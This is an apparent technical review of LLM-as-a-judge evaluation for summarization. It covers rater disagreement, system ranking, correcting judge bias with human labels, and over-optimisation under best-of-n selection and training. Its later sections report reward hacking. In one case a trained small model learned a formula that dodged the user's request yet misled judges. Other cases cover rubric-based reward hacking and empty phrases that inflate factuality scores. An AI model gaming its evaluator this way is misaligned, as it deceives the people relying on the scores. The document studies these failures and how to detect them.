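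Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of disagreement. Raters may interpret the task differently, make mistakes, or have to choose one answer when they consider several acceptable. Suppose two raters both think a summary deserves either a 4 or a 5. If each picks one at random, they will disagree half the time even though they hold the same opinion. If people usually choose the 4 and the judge usually chooses the 5, the judge will seem too generous, even though people would also accept a 5. This could explain some of GPT-4's full marks for relevance.

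Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. They prove that when raters can give only one answer and "either" isn't an option, their answers don't reveal which others they would have accepted, even if they never make mistakes. We therefore can't tell from SummEval's single scores how many of the experts' disagreements were real.

The choice of method can affect which judge looks best. In a test on toxic online comments, the judge that agreed most with raters' single answers matched people's decisions up to 34% less well than the judge chosen by the new method. That result depends partly on assumptions, because each rater gave only one answer per comment and the researchers had to model which other answers the raters would have accepted.

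Telling raters what they disagree about is another way to separate oversights from differences of taste. If one rater missed the words "until May", pointing this out should end the disagreement, but two people who prefer different lengths will probably still disagree. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many of their disagreements may therefore have been oversights, but colleagues can also talk one another into a shared preference. Raters could avoid this by rechecking the disputed detail alone, without seeing anyone else's score.

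## Can a judge still rank the leading systems?

A judge that often picks the wrong one of two good summaries may still correctly rank the systems that wrote them. Averaging over many articles cancels out the judge's random errors, but not a consistent preference for one system.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose one system's summaries are better than another's by 0.1 points on every article, and the judge's scores have a random error of 0.5. By the pairwise formula used for the third view, a single comparison is right 56% of the time. Averaging over n articles divides the error by √n, so

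P(ranks the two systems correctly) = Φ(√n · gap / (s√2)),

where s is the judge's error on one summary. With 100 articles, the ranking is right 92% of the time. If the gap itself varied from article to article, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the figure would be 88%.

Suppose the judge also gives every summary by the worse system an extra 0.15 points, perhaps because that system writes longer summaries. The worse system then scores 0.05 points higher on average than the better one. The table shows how often the judge ranks the two systems correctly.

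| Articles | Random errors only | Random errors and a bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 25 | 76% | 36% |
| 100 | 92% | 24% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 8% |

With this bias, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ranked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by how often their answers matched those of a judge model. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made random mistakes, reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was right 79% of the time, but using it as the judge badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

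They also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two systems also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. The first system therefore scores 95 and the second 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Something similar could happen with summaries if a judge misreads some of the articles. Among systems that understand those articles better than the judge does, it would favour the ones that share more of its mistakes.

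A judge that agrees with the correct labels 85% of the time could still overrate or underrate a given system by up to 15 percentage points. Without knowing how its errors are distributed, a researcher could trust its ranking of two systems only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points.

### Judges tested on whole rankings

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges could rank 63 chat models by their answers to 500 difficult instructions. They prompted ten language models in four ways and added eight reward models, for a total of 48 judges. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers.

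The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it ordered roughly one in twelve pairs of systems differently from the humans. But many of the 63 systems were far apart in quality, so this figure doesn't show how well the judge could order the best few.

Gera and colleagues then measured each judge's bias towards each system by comparing how often the judge preferred that system with how often people did. Many judges had the same biases. Most favoured the model Athene-70B and often ranked it first. Judges also tended to rank an older version of GPT-4 lower than people did (a median of 38th, compared with 27th). Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (r = −0.56). Since judges often share a bias, adding a second judge may not correct the first one's.

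Judges that were better at comparing individual answers didn't always rank systems better. Comparing each answer with a fixed GPT-4 answer gave worse rankings than scoring each answer on its own, except when GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-5 distinguished chatbot answers much better when it saw them side by side, but that advantage may not carry over to ranking systems.

Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This can be useful because a larger difference takes fewer answers to detect. Judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better (r = 0.55). However, people voted on answers to different instructions from those given to the judges, and none of the results are specific to summaries.

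A more recent test, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), had less encouraging results. Five judges ranked nine systems from 4,000 comparisons each. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges put 2 in the opposite order from people, two put 6, and one put 15, close to the 18 expected from guessing. The median Kendall correlation was 0.67, below the preset threshold of 0.8.

Averaging clearly helped most of these judges. Their individual verdicts agreed poorly with people's votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, but four of the five still produced a fairly good ranking. Two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than the larger Opus and Sonnet, which is evidence against any simple version of the third view. A majority vote of all five judges put 4 pairs in the wrong order, so it did worse than the best two judges alone. Nine systems are too few to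 show whether the judges' remaining errors were random or systematic.

### Outliers and close pairs

One very weak system can also inflate system-level correlations, as mT5 probably did for the pooled correlations in MSumBench. In this invented example, the judge cannot rank the first five systems but correctly gives the sixth a low score.

| System | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
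| A | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| B | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| D | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| F | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adding system F raises the Pearson correlation between the two columns from exactly 0 to 0.98. Kendall's τ rises less, from 0 to 0.33.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in research on translation metrics. The correlations depended heavily on which translations the researchers used, and outlying systems often led to "falsely confident conclusions" about how well a metric worked. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared systems in pairs and developed a way to check improvements in a metric's score against human judgments.

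In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) made two changes to the usual test of summarization metrics. They used each metric to score the full test set instead of only the summaries that people had rated, since a metric costs little to run, and they calculated correlations using only pairs of systems with similar scores. They concluded that metrics need to improve where the differences between systems are small, and that researchers need more high-quality human ratings.

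The experts' average ratings for BART and Pegasus in SummEval differ by 0.02 points. If that is the true gap, a judge with a random error of 0.5 points and no bias would rank the two correctly 61% of the time after scoring 100 articles, and 92% of the time after 2,500. Scoring that many articles costs much less with a language-model judge than with people. A panel of experts whose average ratings have an error of 0.3 points would rank the two correctly only 68% of the time after 100 articles. So although ChatGPT agreed with the experts on only 7 of the 11 close pairs, some of the mistakes may have been the experts'.

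### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

If people rate a small random sample of a system's summaries, a researcher can measure the judge's bias towards that system and subtract it. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which uses the estimate

true average ≈ judge's average on many summaries + average of (human rating − judge's score) on the small sample.

Suppose a judge passes 92% of 10,000 summaries. On another 200 summaries by the same system, people pass 85% and the judge passes 93%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so we subtract 8 points from 92% to get a corrected estimate of 84%. This estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

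Its precision is another matter. If the judge's errors vary a lot from one summary to the next, 200 summaries may not be enough to measure its bias well. An improved version gives the judge's scores less weight when they don't follow people's ratings closely, so that the result is never less precise than the human ratings alone. With an unlimited supply of judge's scores, n human ratings are then worth as much as

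n / (1 − ρ²)

ratings without a judge, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings of that system's summaries. This is per-system agreement, so its decline on better systems matters for ranking even if a narrow range of quality fully explains it.

For example, if the published Spearman correlations for relevance are close to the Pearson ones, GPT-4's scores would make 100 human ratings of Improve-abs as informative as about 133. They would make 100 ratings of BART as informative as 102, and would add nothing for Pegasus. A judge would need a per-system correlation of 0.71 to make 100 human ratings as informative as 200.

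### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels a researcher needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

The theorem assumes that each output either passes or fails and that the human labels are correct. It also assumes that people label a random sample of the system's outputs and that the correction method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average. Finally, it assumes that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs pass. This upper limit is what "no more accurate" means, and it makes most sense when judging an output is about as hard as producing it.

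The proof starts from the fact that the judge's verdicts can predict a fraction ρ² of the variation in the human labels. Enough verdicts can remove the uncertainty from that fraction, but only human labels can reduce the rest. Dorner and colleagues then use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no unbiased method does better than 1 / (1 − ρ²).

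They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half. Under the theorem's assumptions, the judge makes at least as many errors as the system has failures. Suppose a system fails 5 times in 100 and the judge makes 5 errors. The judge is most useful if it catches every failure, so that all its errors are false alarms. It then flags 10 outputs, half of them correctly. In this case ρ² is 0.47, and 100 human labels with the judge are as useful as 190 without it. As failures become rarer, ρ² in this best case gets closer to 0.5 but never exceeds it. The full proof uses calculus to check every other way of dividing the errors between missed failures and false alarms.

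The limit is looser for better judges. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system has failures, it can make a set of human labels as useful as one up to four times as large. The limit is tighter on yes-or-no questions if the system correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. The judge then helps at most as much as 12.5% more human labels would.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit with real models on MMLU and MT-Bench. Judges that gave definite answers increased the value of labels by less than a factor of two, and often by far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, and Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than doubled the value of labels for Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

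A judge's correlation with human ratings falls as faults become rare, so using it also saves fewer human labels on better systems. In the next table, the same judge scores two systems, flagging 80% of each system's faulty summaries and 10% of its sound ones.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 40% | 5% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 86% | 90% |
| Squared correlation (ρ²) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
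| What 100 human labels are worth | 200 | 125 |

### Does the limit apply to summaries?

The limit applies most directly to consistency, when people record only whether a summary contains an unsupported claim. GPT-5 Mini matched the experts' yes-or-no labels for 88.7% of the SummEval summaries. If it matched them equally often for every system, the limit would apply to any system with more than 88.7% of its summaries consistent.

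Dorner and colleagues extend their result to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but the human label must still be a pass or a fail, not a rating from 1 to 5. For graded ratings, the formula n / (1 − ρ²) still gives the gain from prediction-powered inference, but the proof that no other unbiased method can do better doesn't apply. The limit of doubling the effective number of human labels doesn't apply either, so a judge that followed people's graded ratings very closely could reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

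Errors in the human ratings make such close agreement unlikely for the best systems. If the ratings of their summaries had a reliability of 0.49, as in the coherence example in the previous section, even a judge whose scores matched each summary's true quality would have a ρ² of 0.49 and would still at most double the value of the ratings.

Ranking systems requires only the differences between their scores, and the best correction for a difference can save more labels than correcting each score separately. But that correction may use a different weight for each pair of systems, so the ranking can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

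### Why old error rates mislead

Another way to correct a judge is to measure its error rates. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of sound ones that it flags. If a share R of a system's summaries is faulty, the judge will flag a share

F = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R,

so R = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The two rates can change with the system, so measuring them once on summaries that people have already labelled, then reusing them for each new system, would save work but could give misleading results. In the study of maths solutions described under the third view, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model and only 17% of those from a stronger one. If 30% of the stronger model's solutions are wrong, and the judge also rejects 5% of the correct ones, it will reject 8.6% of the solutions in total.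 A researcher who put the old rate of 68% into the formula would conclude that only about 6% were wrong. The correction would make the stronger model look much better than it is, and could put it ahead of a rival that makes fewer but more obvious mistakes.

The human-labelled sample should therefore come from the system under evaluation. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use such a sample to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their method estimates the judge's two error rates, then sets a stricter pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. They found that this uncertainty weakens the test, and that in some conditions the human labels alone give a better one.

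Strong systems can easily create those conditions. With the judge in the last table, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the corrected failure rate for the weaker system has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, the same as with the human labels alone. For the stronger system, the standard error is 4.4 points with the judge and 2.2 points with the human labels alone. The judge's false alarms outnumber the real faults, so even a small error in measuring how common they are has a large effect on the estimate.

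To reduce this uncertainty, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. The estimate may be slightly biased, but it varies less from sample to sample. In the paper's tests, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and allowed different error rates in each group reduced it by up to about 30%.

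These restrictions help less when faults are rare. If 100 summaries include 5 faulty ones and the judge flags 3 of them, the method allows any true positive rate from about 36% to 78%. More labels would narrow the range, but a very good system produces few faulty summaries to label.

Choosing carefully which texts people rate can also help. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a judge's agreement with people from as few human ratings as possible. They had other models score all the texts, then drew 20 random subsets and chose the one in which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them across all the texts. People rated only that subset. On 15 datasets, including some from SummEval, this reduced the error of the estimate by an average of 18.7% compared with a random subset, and it reduced the number of ratings needed by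 32.5%. The method could make it cheaper to check a judge on each new system. But it relies on the other models' scores being a reasonable guide to people's, which they may not be for faults that all the models miss.

### When a bias looks like quality

A researcher who suspects that a judge favours long answers might try to estimate the preference from the judge's own verdicts and remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this can't work without further information. They use the standard model

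P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(θ(a) − θ(b) + c · (x(a) − x(b)) + κ),

where σ converts any number into a probability, θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's preference for length and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

If a long answer keeps winning, it may be better, or the judge may favor long answers. If we lower the quality estimate θ for every answer in proportion to its length and raise the length-bias estimate c by the same amount, the predicted verdicts don't change, so no number of comparisons can separate the two explanations. Tests on 48 sets of real verdicts confirmed this, with 26 times as many comparisons providing no extra information about c. Preference for the first answer is easier to measure because we can show a judge the same pair in both orders.

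The usual correction for length normally assumes that length is unrelated to quality. This was false for SummEval, where longer summaries tended to have higher human ratings. Over 20 SummEval articles, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

The researchers suggest two solutions. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons and correct for length only if the corrected ranking matches them at least as well as the original does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests. But even with 40, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time. The other solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, since a preference between them can't be due to quality. This would be harder with summaries, because a longer summary usually includes more of the article.

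The bias depended on the judge. On invented answers where length was unrelated to quality, the correction greatly improved five cheaper judges. Stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, found all the best answers without the correction. That supports the third view. But the best answers were the only ones that were entirely true, so the test doesn't show whether these judges can rank answers that are nearly equal.

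Telling a judge to ignore a bias can also remove real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied answers with added citations and source labels. In one set of answer pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. The strictest instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from choosing worse answers because they had citations.

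But the instructions also made the judges call ties when one answer was moderately better. In these pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Even some of the milder instructions turned judges' correct choices into ties. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem. Leading systems are more likely to differ moderately than by obvious errors.

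Zhao and colleagues largely solved this by using one request to remove the citation styling from both answers, while keeping their conclusions, evidence and omissions, and a second to compare the results. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate cases, but each comparison required two requests instead of one.

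## What happens when a judge's scores are used to choose or train summaries?

When researchers rank systems, they average a judge's random errors over many articles. Those errors don't average out when someone chooses one of several summaries of the same article, and the summary with the highest score is often one that the judge has overrated. Developers routinely choose this way, either by having a system write several summaries and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection) or by training the system to write summaries that score well.

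### How much of the winner's lead is error

If true quality (T) and the judge's error (j) are both normally distributed, then on average a share var(T) / (var(T) + var(j)) of any summary's lead over the average score is real, and the rest is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The table applies it to the highest-scoring of 16 summaries, with the error's standard deviation set at 0.5, as in earlier examples. All leads are in points above the average candidate.

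| Spread of true quality | Winner's lead in judge's score | Winner's lead in true quality | Share of the lead that is error | Lead of the truly best summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 20% | 1.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.27 | 74% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 96% | 0.18 |

If the candidates are mostly good and close together, with a spread of 0.3, about three-quarters of the winner's lead is error. This is hard to detect from the judge's scores. If the spread falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the winner's lead in score stays almost as large, but the real gain is only about an eighth as large.

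In this model, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves equals the correlation between its scores and true quality among the candidates. This share is 0.89 in the top row, 0.51 in the middle row and 0.20 in the bottom row.

Real judges come close to this rule. Landesberg had GPT-5 choose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its choices achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a smaller test of five other judges, the share of the possible gain ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.23, to 69% for GPT-5.2, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.70. These results support the third view, although the reference scores came with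 the dataset and were not new human ratings.

Most of those answers came from different models or instructions. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, the judge's choices achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, but it tested the kind of candidates developers usually choose among.

### Why harder selection can make summaries worse

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, adding candidates never lowers the winner's true quality on average. When true quality has a spread of 0.3, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's true lead over the average candidate from 0.27 to 0.50, while its lead in score rises more, from 1.03 to 1.89. Quality can fall only if the judge makes larger errors on some unusual summaries.

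Suppose one summary in 200 contains something that makes the judge overrate it by about 4 points. Such a summary is only 1 point worse than the average candidate, so it gets the highest score whenever it appears.

| Candidates | Chance that a summary of this kind wins | Winner's average lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.17 |
| 64 | 27% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −0.99 |

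An ordinary test of agreement on 100 summaries would probably include at most one of these cases. Selection finds them because it searches for high scores. Pushing a score up until it no longer tracks what people prefer is called over-optimisation.

### The 2020 experiment and later measurements

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated over-optimisation in summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several models to score well on an early version of their reward model, and varied how far each could move from the starting model. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. People then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries.

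People's preference for the summaries rose with light training, then fell as training continued. The reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers describe the summaries from a model at a distance of 250 as "long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", though they still gave the rough gist of the posts.

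A bias toward longer summaries probably contributed. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger of two reward models scored the new version higher 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When they improved it by making it shorter, the reward model scored it higher about 65% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried using scores to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. Quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, when they used ROUGE instead of the reward models. ROUGE matched people's choices on about 57% of pairs from the models trained on example summaries, but on only 50% of pairs from the model trained on preferences, which is no better than chance.

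To address this, they collected more human judgments. The training data for the final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by models trained against the previous reward model, so the final one could learn from the kinds of summaries that the previous one had overrated.

Human ratings cost too much for a detailed study of the peak, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n selection follows

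true score = d · (α − β · d),

where α reflects the initial improvement and β the damage from over-optimisation. The score peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back where it started at d = α / β, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score. A larger writing model gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, which suggests that a better writer doesn't necessarily exploit a scorer sooner.

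Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't prevent it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law that also includes the amount of preference data and explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments. All three studies treated a model's verdicts as the truth, so they measure how far two scorers diverge and only suggest what people would think.

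### Mistakes about the best summaries matter most

Strong training concentrates a system's output on whatever the judge scores highest, so mistakes about poor summaries soon stop mattering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, express this as a formula. Rank all possible outputs from 0 to 1 by the judge's score, and let q(u) be the true rank of the output that the judge ranks at u. After training, the average true rank is

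∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)), integrating from 0 to 1,

where a smaller β (unrelated to the β above) means stronger training. With β at 0.1, the tenth of outputs that the judge scores highest receives 63% of the weight, and the bottom half receives less than 1%. A judge that put the worst half in reverse order would therefore do almost no harm. If it reversed the best half instead, ever stronger training would lead towards an output of only median quality.

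This makes the first view more worrying for training than for measurement. But the formula assumes that the judge gives equally good outputs the same score, so it leaves out random errors and preferences for a particular style.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write checklists for marking answers and refine them by comparing two answers. Across four test sets, models trained on checklists refined with excellent answers had win rates 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher than models trained on checklists refined with good ones. GPT-4.1 also picked the winners, so people may not have noticed the improvement.

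### Raising scores with empty sentences

Some scorers are easy to exploit. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested five consistency metrics and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. They wrote two pieces of text that add no facts to a summary. One was the phrase "the document discusses", which they built from word pairs that were especially common in high-scoring summaries. The other was a sentence claiming that the summary followed from the document.

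Adding one of these pieces of empty text to a summary raised its score on most of the metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In one hand-picked case, the addition raised a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76 on the metric AlignScore. Several metrics scored the empty text alone higher than real summaries.

GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed, which is a point in favour of language-model judges. But when an article contradicted a well-known fact, the judge sometimes preferred a summary that stated the fact to one that followed the article. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for accurate articles. An error that rare would barely affect a correlation, but it could become common among summaries chosen for their high scores.

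Reward models have similar gaps, and a larger model doesn't close them all. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' tests, the smaller reward model usually preferred a reference summary with "What should I do?" added to the end, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, not requests for advice. The larger model usually preferred the original summary, but it preferred a post's title written twice to the title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

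### Training against language-model judges

Two fixed sentences are a mild test, because a model in training can try thousands of variations. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models against Qwen3 judges that had learned to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds agreed with the stronger judge to a similar degree.

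When models were trained with judges that scored immediately, those judges' scores kept rising while those of the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, began to fall. When the training judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but the answers were not good. A trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned a formula that avoided the user's request and misled the judges. The formula also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred this small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A stronger second judge is therefore not always a safe check on the first.

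Researchers who train summarizers often skip human evaluation because it takes too long. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) used GPT-4.1 instead, because each summary covered several documents. GPT-4.1 preferred the new system's summaries to those from ordinary fine-tuning by 64 to 36 when the new system's summary came first, and by 57 to 43 when it came second.

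In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), OpenAI's o1 scored summaries of information about users, and human annotators verified its scores and reasons. One system had learned to exploit its training reward, and its summaries were less accurate and less concise. The annotators did not rate the summaries independently, so o1's reasons may have swayed them.

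### LLM-ReSum, a system that revises its own summaries

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's comments as well as its scores. A model writes a summary and then rates it from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each score. If any score is below 4, the model rewrites the summary using those reasons. It stops when every score reaches 4 or after three rounds. If no version passes, it returns the one whose lowest score is highest.

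The researchers also tested how well language-model judges agree with people. The table gives Kendall correlations for a majority vote of three open models. QAGS is a collection of human checks on consistency.

| Summaries | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| News (QAGS, CNN/DailyMail) | 0.65 | – |
| News (QAGS, XSum) | 0.62 | – |
| Patents | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Scientific papers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
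| Government reports | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Reddit posts | 0.29 | 0.33 |

These rows are hard to compare because, judging from the published values, they seem to use different kinds of correlation. Those for SummEval, patents, papers and reports seem to be system-level correlations, which tend to be high, while the others seem to compare individual summaries. The patent values appear to come from only five systems, so reversing the order of one pair would change the correlation by 0.2.

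The weak results on papers and reports are still a concern because older metrics did better there, with one reaching 0.70 for accuracy on papers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weak results to document length, which they list as about 27,000 words. Their lengths look like character counts, though, since they list the Reddit summaries at 227 words when the original task limited them to 48 word fragments. If so, the weak results begin with documents of perhaps 4,500 words.

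Revision raised the average scores across all summaries by at most 0.5%, because few scored below 4. Among those that did, accuracy on CNN stories rose from 3.20 to 4.25, and coverage on Daily Mail stories from 3.00 to 4.17. But these are the model's own scores, and they would tend to rise even if the summaries got no better, because low scores are often partly due to the judge's error. In the noise model with a spread of 0.3, a summary that scores 1 point below average is, on average, only 0.26 points below in true quality, so an equally good rewrite would score 0.74 points higher on average.

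The human check is therefore the important evidence. Evaluators compared original and revised summaries of about 90 documents without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time overall, 97% for coverage, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. So revision clearly added content that people wanted, but it improved accuracy less and did not improve clarity.

The number of evaluators in this check is unclear, because the text describes three but a table lists 29. The comparison probably included revisions that the system wouldn't normally make, because the documents were a random sample and most pairs would have been identical if the system had revised only summaries that scored below 4. The comparison also didn't control for length, which could have helped the revised versions on coverage.

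### Using a judge as a filter

A judge that can't pick the best summary may still be good at rejecting bad ones. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5 scored them below the ordinary answers in 98.2% of pairs, excluding ties. When both answers were ordinary, it ranked 67.6% of pairs correctly, again excluding ties.

Suppose a system's summaries are nearly equal in quality, except that one in 20 is 2 points worse. A judge with an error of 0.5 rejects any summary that scores more than 1 point below the good ones, and the system writes another. The judge rejects about 98% of the bad summaries and about 2% of the good ones. The share of bad summaries falls from 5% to about 0.1%, which raises average quality by almost 0.1 points, and the system writes about 108 summaries for every 100 that pass. Using the same judge to pick the best of 16 good summaries with a spread of 0.1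 gains 0.03 points and requires 16 summaries per article.

A filter also gives less reward for exploiting the judge's mistakes, because a summary gains nothing from scoring far above the pass mark. But it works only for faults that the judge can detect. If developers train a system to pass the filter, the system may learn to make the faults that the judge misses.

### Signs that selection has outrun the judge

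The clearest warning sign is that the training judge's scores rise but no other measure improves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models, not used in training, checked the same criteria. Each agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

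When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising after scores from the three stronger models had levelled off. In medicine, of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to count as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On a separate medical test, the trained model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and results on the separate test kept improving.

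Even with the better judge, strong models that compared whole answers without the list of criteria preferred the answers the model gave before training. After training, its answers were more complete but less correct and less concise. Summaries with the same problem would get longer and cover more, but become less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap between the two narrowed while the model was really improving. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked.

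After best-of-n selection, a developer can check the winners' lead by rescoring them with another judge. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the second judge's scores show only the real part of the lead. In the example with a spread of 0.3, the lead would shrink from 1.03 points to 0.27. Judges often share biases, so a lead that remains after rescoring may still be false. Stock phrases that recur in summaries of unrelated articles are another reason to doubt the lead.

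Only people can determine whether the summaries a judge chooses are actually better. They should compare each chosen summary with a random candidate for the same article, without knowing which is which. About 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for the chosen summaries. If that preference shrinks as the number of candidates or training steps grows, while the judge's scores still rise, the developer should go back to the version that people liked best.
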